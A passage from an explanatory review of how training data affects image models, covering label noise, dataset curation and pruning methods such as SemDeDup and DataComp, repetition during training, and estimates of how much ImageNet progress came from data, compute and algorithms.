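By the squared rule above, a dataset with 20% random label errors needs about 1.6 times as many images as a clean one, and a dataset with 50% needs four times as many. Web collections hundreds of times larger than ImageNet-1k easily meet that requirement. But Sun and colleagues got better object detection by pretraining on about a million checked ImageNet images than on 30 million JFT images. Random errors in a fifth of the labels would explain little of this gap, so most of it must come from systematic errors,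 the uneven mix of classes or the training settings.

Emam and colleagues conclude that, for pretraining, money is generally better spent on labelling more data for the target task than on cleaning the pretraining labels. This seems right for moderate random noise, since the networks pretrained on Instagram images lost little accuracy from it and then learned the ImageNet classes from checked labels. The conclusion is less convincing when half of the labels are wrong.

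Adding more images also cannot supply information that the labels lack. A hashtag does not show where in the picture an object is. When Mahajan and colleagues trained networks to locate people's joints, those pretrained on a billion Instagram images scored 65.3, compared with 67.0 for those pretrained on ImageNet.

Systematic labelling errors can go unnoticed because networks learn them and score higher on a validation set that contains the same errors. More than three quarters of the ImageNet images with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the official label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. Two of the strongest models matched it 71% of the time, so they had learned which object ImageNet's labelling process tended to pick.

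## Can a smaller, better-chosen training set beat a larger one?

Models trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs and on LAION's 2.3 billion reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy, so the choice of images can matter as much as their number. Researchers call this selection curation. They discard bad images, remove duplicates or change the balance between common and rare subjects, using programs for collections of this size.

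A model trained on a smaller, curated dataset may reach the same accuracy with less training, because the omitted images would have added little. It may also reach higher accuracy with the same amount of training, because it trains on the good images several times instead of on every image once.

### Four ways to select images

Most selection methods start by running every image through a trained network, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content have similar embeddings. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, and equals 1 if they point in the same direction. Researchers also sort embeddings into groups with k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among them, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop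 changing.

Removing near-duplicates is the simplest use of these tools. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, applied it to 440 million image-text pairs from LAION:

1. They computed an embedding of each image with a CLIP model, ignoring the captions.
2. They sorted the embeddings into 50,000 clusters. Comparing every image with every other would have taken about 190 quadrillion comparisons, and comparing only within clusters took about 5 trillion.
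3. Within each cluster, they treated two images as duplicates if their similarity was above a threshold.
4. From each set of duplicates, they kept the image farthest from the cluster's centre and deleted the rest.

About 30% of the images had a duplicate even at a similarity above 0.999, and half had one at 0.97. Many were product photographs that seemed to come from several online shops, with different margins or crops. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

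Abbas and colleagues then trained CLIP models on the pairs left after deduplication. Removing 37% of the pairs did not lower zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, and removing half lowered it by less than half a point. Removing the same number at random lowered accuracy much more. Each model made 32 passes over its dataset, so halving the dataset also halved the training time. The main benefit was faster training, although accuracy also rose on about 20 of 30 tests after the 37% cut. Web images carry social biases that deduplication can affect, so *FairDeDup* proposes a modified version of the method.

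Filtering by image-text match requires captions. A CLIP model computes one embedding for the picture and one for its caption, and the filter keeps the pair only if the two are similar enough. LAION used a threshold of 0.28, which keeps about a tenth of a raw web crawl. A picture of a sale banner can pass easily if its caption repeats the words on the banner, even though a model can learn almost nothing about objects from the picture. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called T-MARS, which addresses this by masking the text in each picture before computing the similarity.

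In retrieval, researchers start from a seed set of trusted images and add the most similar images from a large uncurated pool. Meta built the training set for *DINOv2* (2023), a self-supervised model, this way. It contains 142 million images, from a pool of 1.2 billion according to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026). The seeds came from existing vision datasets. The team retrieved four similar images for each of 1.58 million landmark photographs. For 397,121 pictures of museum objects, they retrieved 62.9 million images by cluster and kept one million.

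Images can be balanced across clusters without captions or seeds. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) cluster the images, then cluster the centres of those clusters, and repeat this several times. This produces a hierarchy in which small groups, such as one breed of dog, can sit inside larger ones. They then sample evenly from the groups so that a subject with millions of pictures does not crowd out the others.

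*MarineSet* (2026), which applies the method to underwater sound recordings, gives the rule for how many items to take from each cluster. The researcher sets one cap for all clusters, choosing the value that brings the total closest to the target size. If three clusters contain 10, 100 and 1,000 images and the target is 150, the cap is 70, so the sample includes all 10 images from the smallest cluster and 70 from each of the others.

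### Keeping the hard examples

Removing duplicates saves a fixed share of the data. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked in *Beyond neural scaling laws* whether selection could go further and make the error fall faster than a power law.

A simple case shows why a smaller, better-chosen training set might beat a larger one. Suppose a model must locate a threshold between 0 and 1 from random points, each labelled as above or below it. After 1,000 points, the threshold lies in a gap about 0.002 wide, and deleting the 998 points that are not at the edges of the gap would not change the answer. With 10,000 points the gap is ten times narrower, and the model still needs only two of them.

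Sorscher and colleagues analysed a version with many dimensions. A simple linear classifier, the teacher, labels random points, and another, the student, learns from them. Points far from the teacher's boundary are easy and points close to it are hard. If the student trains on n random points, its error falls as 1/n, because each new point adds less information than the one before. If it trains only on the hardest points from an ever larger pool, each new point keeps adding information, and its error can fall exponentially, so that each fixed number of extra points, rather than each doubling, cuts the error by the same factor.

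This result has several conditions:

- **The share kept must shrink as the pool grows.** Keeping a fixed share, such as the hardest fifth, speeds up learning at first, but the error then settles back into the 1/n law.
- **The pool must be large.** With little data, the student does better on the easy examples, which give it the rough position of the boundary. The team saw the same switch from easy to hard examples with a ResNet on CIFAR-10.
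- **The ranking must be accurate.** Nobody knows the true boundary in advance, so researchers estimate difficulty with a preliminary model. If its boundary is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain. If it is off by 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

The exponential law also accounts only for the size of the final training set. Someone still has to collect the whole pool it was selected from, and most measures of difficulty require labeling that pool.

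On ImageNet, the team tested eight existing measures of image difficulty and two new ones. The best existing measure was memorisation, which compares how likely networks are to classify an image correctly when it is in their training set and when it is not. Calculating this takes a great deal of computation. One of the new measures needs no labels. It clusters the embeddings from a self-supervised model and treats images far from every cluster centre as hard. It performed as well as memorisation as long as at least 70–80% of the images were kept. The team could drop about 20% of ImageNet without losing accuracy. Every measure removed more images from some classes than from others, so this required partly rebalancing the classes.

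At the exponent that Hestness and colleagues measured for top-5 error, dropping 20% of the images at random would raise that error by about 11%, for example from 7.0% to 7.8%, so the saving is real but modest. ImageNet may be unusually hard to prune because people had already removed its bad images. Pruning worked much better for fine-tuning. A vision transformer pretrained on the full ImageNet collection did at least as well on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on a selected 10% of the training images as after fine-tuning on all of them.

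Researchers disagree about whether selecting examples can beat the power law in practice. Sorscher and colleagues found that error fell faster than a power law on parts of the curves for ImageNet and two smaller datasets. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues in response that selecting examples by a score cannot beat the power law, because it is generally unsuitable once 30% or less of the data remains. Exponential scaling requires keeping ever smaller shares of the data, which is where the paper predicts these methods will fail. The ImageNet results do not settle the dispute in favour of exponential scaling, since accuracy held up only until about 80% of the images were left.

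Keeping the hardest images also tends to keep the labelling errors, because mislabelled photographs are hard for a model. Beyer and colleagues improved accuracy by removing images with doubtful labels.

### Different filters on the same pool

Datasets usually come with their own models and training settings, which makes it hard to tell how much the data contributed. In *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), participants instead receive the same pool of image-text pairs and the same CLIP training code, and compete by choosing which pairs to train on. The organisers score each model zero-shot on 38 tests.

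The pool comes in four sizes, from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs. The number of pairs a model sees in training, counting repeats, equals the size of the pool. A model trained on all 12.8 billion pairs therefore sees each pair once, while a model trained on a filtered subset of 1.4 billion sees each about nine times.

Gadre and colleagues tested several simple filters themselves. Some of their results, in per cent, were:

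| Filter | Share of pool kept | ImageNet, 1.28 billion pool | ImageNet, 12.8 billion pool | Average of 38 tests, 12.8 billion pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45.9 | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| LAION's rules (English caption, similarity above 0.28) | 10% | 55.3 | 75.5 | 63.6 |
| Best 30% by image-text match | 30% | 57.8 | 76.4 | 65.0 |
| Best 30% by match, and similar to ImageNet images | 11% | 63.1 | 79.2 | 66.3 |

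For the last filter, the team sorted the images into 100,000 clusters, found the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training image, and kept a pair only if its image was in one of those clusters and its text matched the image well. On the largest pool, this cut the ImageNet error by a quarter, from 27.7% to 20.8%. Based on the exponents Cherti and colleagues measured, getting the same improvement from compute alone would take about 6 to 14 times as much.

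A model trained on DataComp-1B, the filtered set of 1.4 billion image-text pairs, reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet. With the same amount of training, the same model reached 75.5% when trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs and 73.1% when trained on LAION's 2.3 billion. A larger model trained on LAION's pairs with nine times the compute reached only 78.5%.

Shrinking the pool at random never improved results, and small random subsets did much worse than the whole pool. Filtering by image-text match gave the best results when it kept about 30% of the pool. The source of the pairs mattered less than the filter. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION's filtering rules to their own pool, the resulting model scored 55.3% on ImageNet, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same number of pairs from LAION.

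### Curating images without captions

Self-supervised models cannot rely on captions to sort good data from bad, and researchers noticed early that they did worse when trained on uncurated images. In *Divide and Contrast*, Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021) found that models trained on ImageNet were much better than models trained on less curated web photographs. They suspected that the wider and more uneven mix of subjects in the web photographs was the cause.

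Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, a report from Meta, compared ways of closing this gap. They started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. Balancing across clusters, with five levels of clusters, reduced these to 1.7 billion. They also made a set by retrieval from seed datasets. Their final mixture combined both with public vision datasets, including ImageNet. They trained a model on each kind of data for the same number of steps, with these results:

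| Training data | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | ImageNet, new last layer | Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | Species (iNaturalist) | Finding Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 80.1 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced across clusters | 79.4 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieved from seeds | 84.0 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Mixture | 84.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

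The mixture did best on every test. It beat the raw images by 2.4 points on ImageNet with a new last layer, by 17 points on species and by 23 points on landmarks. The gains on species and landmarks are consistent with the shortage of rare subjects that Udandarao and colleagues found in web crawls.

At the team's batch size, each model saw about 820 million images, fewer than either the raw pool or the balanced set contained. The differences between the results on those two sets therefore come from the mix of images, not from repetition.

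### How the training budget changes the answer

A strict filter leaves fewer images, so long training repeats each one many times. Goyal and colleagues tested when this repetition starts to matter by training CLIP models on either all 128 million pairs in a DataComp pool or the tenth that passed LAION's similarity threshold. When each model had seen 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered set led by an average of 7.5 points across 18 tests. The lead then shrank, and after about 450 million pairs the unfiltered data was ahead. By then, each filtered pair had been used about 35 times and each unfiltered pair fewer than four times.

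To describe this, they extended the power law so that its exponent shrinks with every pass over the same data:

exponent on pass k = b · (1/2)^((k−1)/τ)

b is the exponent for new data, and τ is the number of passes after which b has halved. They split the pool into tenths by T-MARS score and measured each separately. b was 0.18 for the best tenth and 0.10 for the fourth-best. But by the fourth pass, the model gained less from the best tenth than from a first pass over the third-best.

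They used these measurements to predict the ImageNet error for mixtures of the tenths without training on the mixtures, and test runs matched the predictions well. Keeping the top 10% was best for up to 100 million pairs seen, the top 20% for between 100 and 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

DataComp stops training each model once it has seen as many pairs as the pool holds, so its main results provide little evidence about longer training. Gadre and colleagues found that changing the number of training steps hardly altered the ranking of the filters, but Goyal and colleagues trained for up to five times the pool size. Goyal and colleagues tested the reversal only on 128 million pairs. Filtering may stop helping later for larger pools, because in contrastive learning a pool ten times as large offers a hundred times as many comparisons between pictures and captions.

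Repetition does not always hurt. Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, published in October, trained self-supervised models on random subsets of seven datasets. Within each comparison, all the models saw the same total number of images, counting repeats. The team then classified test images by their nearest neighbours in each model's representation and averaged the accuracy over several tasks:

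| Dataset | Images in full set | Share used | Images seen | Change against full set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxar (satellite) | 51 million | 1.5% | 200 million | +3.11 |
| Maxar (satellite) | 51 million | 1.5% | 400 million | +3.57 |
| SATLAS (satellite) | 11 million | 6.25% | 300 million | +1.13 |
| Ego4D (first-person video) | 38 million | 6.25% | 400 million | +1.10 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | about 50% | 20 million | +0.93 |
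| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | about 50% | 100 million | −4.65 |

The 1.5% subset of the Maxar collection has about 750,000 images. The model saw each of them more than 250 times, compared with about four times per image for the full set. Satellites photograph the same places repeatedly, so most of the collection is redundant. ImageNet's images are more varied, so halving the set removes objects and views that no other image replaces.

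Redundancy explains why a small subset could do as well as the whole collection, but not why it did better. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that the subset may leave out images that are unhelpful for the tests. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because they used the same training settings for every subset size, and those settings may have suited the small sets better. Accuracy with the full Maxar set fell by 1.63 points as training increased from 50 million to 400 million images seen, so something went wrong during the longer runs.

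The Maxar advantage appeared with three model sizes and with a second training method. It was much smaller, 0.76 points at 200 million images seen, when the team trained a simple classifier on the representations instead of using nearest neighbours. The team trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much of each difference was due to chance. This matters most for the gains of about one point.

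How the subset was chosen hardly mattered. After 50 million images seen in training, a random subset of 750,000 Maxar images gave 92.0%, a subset of the same size balanced across clusters gave 91.9%, and the full set gave 90.2%. After 100 million, the random subset was still ahead of the full set, but the balanced one was slightly behind it.

No one can yet predict the best subset size from short training runs. The team fitted a formula to runs of up to 50 million images seen, using the number of different images and the number of repeats. It predicted longer runs better than older formulas on three of the seven datasets. On ImageNet, its average error was 9.5 points, compared with 5.1 for a formula that ignores the number of different images.

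### Curation for models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models combine an image model with a language model to answer questions about pictures or read charts. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested how much curation alone could improve these models. It started with about 10 million single-image examples from a public dataset and kept the model design, training recipe and total amount of training fixed. To curate the data, it removed duplicates and poor examples, changed the mix of topics, and added synthetic examples.

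The curated data raised the average score of a model with a 2-billion-parameter language model by 11.7 points across 20 public benchmarks. A model half that size gained 13.0 points, and one twice that size gained 14.0. The 2-billion-parameter model came within 1.8 points of Qwen3-VL-2B, a public model trained with about 87 times as much compute.

The company has a commercial interest in showing a large effect. It also added synthetic examples, so the gains do not measure the effect of selection alone. But it reported separate results for the 11 benchmarks that had influenced the curation, where the score rose by 15.4 points, and for the 9 that had not, where it rose by 7.2 points.

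Four of the 11 benchmarks test whether a model can point to an object in a picture, and these gained about 34 points on average. The other seven gained only 4.8 points, less than the 7.2 gained on benchmarks that had played no part. The gap between 15.4 and 7.2 may therefore come more from the original data's weakness on one skill than from fitting to the tests in general.

### Are the filters fitted to ImageNet?

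Researchers used ImageNet itself to choose several of these training sets. The best DataComp filter keeps web images that resemble ImageNet's training photographs, and another keeps captions that contain ImageNet class names. In Siméoni and colleagues' mixture, one training batch in ten contains only ImageNet-1k images, so even their short runs went through that dataset about 64 times, without using its labels.

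Copies of the test images are unlikely to explain DataComp's gains. Gadre and colleagues removed near-duplicates of all their test images from the pool, about 3% of what they had downloaded. They also kept three test sets secret for a year to discourage participants from tuning their filters to the known ones.

The filters can still favour ImageNet's subjects and style of photograph. Selecting for similarity to ImageNet, as well as for image-text match, raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points. It raised the average over all 38 tests, which include ImageNet and six variants of it, by 1.3 points. On the tests of matching pictures with captions, it added 2.0 points.

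Siméoni and colleagues' results allow another check, because balancing across clusters uses no seed images. Compared with raw images, balancing raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points with a new last layer and lowered it by 0.7 with nearest neighbours. Retrieval from seeds raised it by 1.9 and 3.9 points, respectively. Most of the gain on ImageNet thus came from choosing images like those in existing datasets. Balancing still added 11 points on species and 22 on landmarks, so much of the benefit of curation does not show up in ImageNet scores. The check is imperfect because the clusters came from DINOv2 embeddings, and Meta had used seeds from vision datasets to retrieve DINOv2's own training images.

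Choosing training images of everyday animals, tools and vehicles is sensible for a model meant to recognise them, and the resulting gain in ImageNet accuracy is real. But it makes ImageNet accuracy a less reliable measure of general ability. Across the many training sets that Gadre and colleagues tried, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the average over all the tests, but its correlation with individual tests varied widely and was sometimes negative. The filter that gives the highest ImageNet accuracy can therefore be a poor choice for a particular task.

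## How much of the progress came from data, and how much from compute and algorithms?

Record top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from about 63% in 2012 to just over 90% in 2021. By then researchers had thousands of times more images to train on, far more compute and better training methods, and the record models usually combined all three. But some writers have argued that data determined the rate of progress.

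### Did the algorithms wait for datasets?

Alexander Wissner-Gross, whom Li and Deng quoted in their slides, made this argument in 2016 in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. He took six famous advances in AI and counted how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time:

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
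| IBM's Deep Blue beats the chess champion Garry Kasparov | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies ImageNet photographs almost as well as people | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

When the breakthroughs Wissner-Gross examined took place, the algorithms behind them were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets less than three. He suggested that the algorithms needed for many future breakthroughs are already in the literature, and that researchers might reach those breakthroughs ten times faster by building datasets.

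He used only six cases and chose them for their fame. The list leaves out datasets that led to no famous advance, so it can't show how often a new dataset leads to one. The two ages are also hard to compare, because he dated each algorithm from an early ancestor and some datasets from their latest version. He counts GoogLeNet as a variant of a 25-year-old network, but the winning ImageNet error more than halved between 2012 and 2014 on the same images, so newer data cannot explain the improvement.

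Some of the datasets were also the benchmarks used to measure the advance. Nobody could approach human accuracy on ImageNet before ImageNet existed, and researchers tend to compete on a benchmark while it is new. The time between the release of such a dataset and the first major success on it will therefore be short, whatever caused the success.

Wissner-Gross did not consider the age of the hardware, which was probably about as new as the datasets. The hardware for AlexNet, for example, was about as new as ImageNet. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) report in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that neural networks were still too slow for large-scale use in 2009. Graphics cards first made them 5 to 15 times faster, and by 2012 more than 35 times faster.

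Jack Morris went further in 2025, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He describes four breakthroughs, each of which let researchers learn from a new source of data:

- AlexNet used ImageNet.
- Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, used the text of the web.
- Chatbots learned from people's judgements of good answers.
- Reasoning models learned from automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers.

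Morris thinks the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s, and that without AlexNet another network might have made use of ImageNet.

Morris concludes that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any model can learn from it. His main evidence is that one group spent about a year adjusting a rival to the transformer, and the rival ended up performing about as well as a transformer trained on the same data.

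*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the 2020 paper that introduced vision transformers, reported that they needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer convolutional network and found that the two performed similarly. Their network, pretrained on about four billion labelled Google images, reached 90.4% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. They estimated that a vision transformer that reached 90.2% had used about 10% more compute.

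But two designs can reach the same accuracy for reasons other than a limit in the data. The accuracy of Smith and colleagues' models kept rising as they used more compute on the same images, and they conclude that compute and data are the two most important factors. By 2021, the best models trained on ImageNet-1k without extra images reached about 87% accuracy, cutting AlexNet's error by almost two thirds.

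### A better recipe for an old network

Some of that improvement came from training alone. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, took the ResNet-50 design from 2015, left it unchanged and looked for the best way to train it on ImageNet-1k:

| Training recipe | Passes over the images | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 90 | 75.3 |
| Standard version in the PyTorch library | 90 | 76.1 |
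| New, short | 100 | 78.1 |
| New, medium | 300 | 79.8 |
| New, long | 600 | 80.4 |

The new recipes use stronger data augmentation, including blended pairs of images, and train the network to recognise both classes in each blend. They also update the weights with a different method and reduce the size of the updates smoothly instead of in steps. Repeating one recipe with 100 different random starts changed the accuracy by only about 0.1 points, so chance does not explain the gains.

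The short recipe gives the clearest evidence that better algorithms helped. It trains on smaller images, so it needs a little over half the computation of the original recipe, but it is 2.8 points more accurate. Gaining the other 2.3 points takes about seven times the short recipe's training time, so that gain comes partly from compute. For comparison, pretraining on 300 million images added 1.7 points to the larger ResNet that Sun and colleagues used.

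These results also cast doubt on many claims for new designs. Researchers often compare a new network trained with the latest recipe to the published score of an old one, so the new design gets credit for gains the old one could also have had. Training both networks with the same recipe can also be unfair, because a recipe tuned for one may not suit the other. For example, a vision transformer did better with the medium recipe than with the long one.

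### Less compute for the same accuracy

Another way to measure algorithms is to fix the accuracy and ask how much compute it takes to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a study from OpenAI, retrained well-known networks on ImageNet until each matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They split the savings into fewer passes over the images and less calculation per pass:

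| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in calculation per pass | Total saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 times | 2 times | 44 times |

GoogLeNet used more computation per pass over the training data than AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer passes to reach the same accuracy that it used less in total. EfficientNet-b0 needed only four passes, or about five million images counting repeats, compared with 90 passes and 115 million images for AlexNet. Better algorithms can thus save data as well as compute, in the sense that a network needs to see each image fewer times.

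A 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years means that the compute required halved every 16 months. Computer chips improving at their traditional rate would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The two gains multiply, since researchers can run a more efficient program on a faster chip.

AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the reduction in compute would be 30-fold instead of 44-fold. But Hernandez and Brown think 44-fold may also be far too low, because it is measured from AlexNet and so leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier models.

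The estimate depends even more on the accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how fast the compute required to reach different levels of top-1 accuracy fell. It halved about every 8 months for a target of 60%, every 5 months for 84% and in less than a month for 88%. Old networks would need enormous amounts of compute to reach the hardest targets, so nearly all the progress there is attributed to newer designs.

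### Dividing the credit three ways

Erdil and Besiroglu wanted to avoid picking a target, and to include data. They collected the accuracy, date, training compute and number of training images of 124 models from published papers. They took at most three models from each paper and left out later re-implementations of old designs. Most papers do not report compute, so they estimated it from the size of the network and the number of images processed, or from the hardware and training time. They then fitted this law:

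accuracy = S(C) · S(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 · (year − 2012) + 0.063 · ln(images)

S(x) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and flattens near both ends. Compute and images are expressed as multiples of the amounts AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. C is effective compute and D is effective data. The year is a proxy for algorithms, assuming that later models use their compute and images better.

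Under this law, the credit for a gain depends on the order in which one adds the inputs. Consider a model from 2020 with 10,000 times AlexNet's compute and 300 million images. The law gives AlexNet an accuracy of 60.7% and the later model 88.2%. Changing one input at a time divides the 27.6 points like this:

| Order of the changes | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, compute, data | 17.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
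| Algorithms, data, compute | 17.7 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Compute, algorithms, data | 7.1 | 17.2 | 3.2 |
| Compute, data, algorithms | 7.0 | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| Data, algorithms, compute | 18.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Data, compute, algorithms | 7.0 | 17.9 | 2.7 |
| **Average** | **12.4** | **12.1** | **3.0** |

No single order of adding the three factors divides the credit fairly, because whichever of algorithms and compute is added first gets most of it. Averaging each factor's credit over all the orders gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of each player's share of a joint gain. The averages are 45% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 11% for data.

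Erdil and Besiroglu did this for 11 pairs of real models. Five of them show the range:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNeXt-101 is a later relative of ResNet-50. BiT-L is a very large ResNet and ViT-H/14 a vision transformer, both pretrained on JFT-300M. Across all 11 pairs, Epoch AI, the research group that published the study, attributed between 25% and 71% of the progress to algorithms and between 29% and 50% to compute. It attributed between 12% and 28% to data in the pairs where the number of images had grown. Epoch AI summarizes the split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

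Much of the variation in estimates of data's contribution comes from which models are compared. AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 all trained on ImageNet-1k, so the gains between them can't be attributed to data. Later comparisons start from networks that already included the large early gains from algorithms, so a larger share of the remaining improvement is attributed to the increase to 300 million images.

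The law is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms double the effective compute every nine months, but their 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months. Because they had so few models, quite different sets of coefficients fitted the results almost equally well. The effect of data was the hardest to estimate, and it took unrealistic values in about 5% of trial fits until they added a mild assumption that the coefficients are not far from zero.

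### Why data's share looks so small

Models trained only on ImageNet-1k use the same number of images as AlexNet, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of dataset size. The estimate of that effect therefore rests on models trained with outside images, which were mostly recent and large. If these models did well, the law has little basis for separating the effects of their images, compute and date.

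The sample also contains hardly any models trained on fewer images than AlexNet, and the law's predictions are far too high in that range. It predicts that a network with AlexNet's compute and 1% of the images, about 13 per class, would still reach 58% accuracy, less than three points below AlexNet. Hestness and colleagues found that ResNets did little better than guessing with fewer than 25 images per class. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the law far outside the range of their models. The 10% credited to data is therefore an estimate of what researchers gained by going beyond 1.28 million images, not of what the first 1.28 million contributed.

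Even beyond that point, data has a much weaker effect in Erdil and Besiroglu's law than in Hestness and colleagues' experiments. Under the law, doubling the number of images cuts the part of the error that depends on data by about 4%, while in the experiments it cut the whole error by about 19%. Some of the difference arises because web images with rough labels help less than additional ImageNet photographs. Hestness and colleagues also enlarged their networks as they added images, so some of their gain would count as compute under the law.

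The law depends on the number of images but not on their quality. The best filter on DataComp's largest pool cut the ImageNet error by a quarter with the same amount of training. An accounting based only on the date, the compute and the number of images would attribute this gain to algorithms. It would even give data a negative share, because the filtered set was smaller.

### Newer estimates from language models

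Later studies of the same question mostly concern language models. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress, at least over the previous three years, came from better data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of data and training recipe separately. They chose one public recipe, including the network design, and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. In the largest runs, models trained on the 2025 text needed 12.0 times less compute to match the score of models trained on the 2019 text. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut compute by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were nearly independent, since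 adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Most of the text collections were different selections from the same web archive, so the factor of 12 mainly measures curation. This factor is close to the result for images, where the best DataComp filter had about the same effect as using 6 to 14 times as much compute. Patel and Han expect curation to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also point out that many improvements in model design were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot show.

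Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the value of an algorithm can depend heavily on scale. Earlier work estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team tested the main innovations in small models and added published estimates for the rest, including better data, but could account for an improvement of less than 100 times. However, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, grew from about 8 times to 29 times as they trained to a lower error. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency about 350 times. This extends the measured curves over several factors of ten, so the number is very uncertain.

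Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) concludes that better data and scale-dependent algorithms probably both explain a lot of the measured progress, though neither explanation fully fits the numbers. If the same is true of vision, some of the 45% that Erdil and Besiroglu attributed to algorithms came from data, and some was possible only because compute grew.

### Forecasts from one input

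Because the law multiplies two terms that cannot exceed 1, each term limits accuracy. With AlexNet's compute and the algorithms of 2012, the compute term is 0.71, so no number of images could bring accuracy above 71%. With AlexNet's images and the same algorithms, the data term is 0.86, so no amount of compute could bring accuracy above 86%. An increase in data or compute therefore raises accuracy more when the other has grown too. Zhai and colleagues observed such a limit directly when their smallest model gained nothing from a hundred times more images.

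In the law, a year of better algorithms has the same effect as a fixed multiple of compute, so one can replace the other. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this is too simple, because the best algorithms may need a lot of compute before they improve performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them.

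Forecasts that extend a single trend can be wrong in either direction. Thompson and colleagues fitted ImageNet error against compute alone and estimated that cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times more compute. They treated this as a measure of how much more efficient the methods must become, and did not expect anyone to use that much compute. The estimate also depends on the formula, and another curve that fitted about equally well gave an increase of ten trillion times.

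Extending only the trend in algorithms gives a much more optimistic answer. If algorithms double effective compute every nine months, they would supply the factor of 100,000 in about 12 years, with no increase in actual compute. At Hernandez and Brown's rate of 16 months, it would take about 22 years. But researchers measured both rates while compute was growing quickly, which makes the two contributions hard to separate, as Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes. Compute is still growing at the frontier of AI, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute increases about fivefold a year and the size of training datasets about 2.5-fold. If compute stopped growing, the progress that researchers now attribute to algorithms could slow too.

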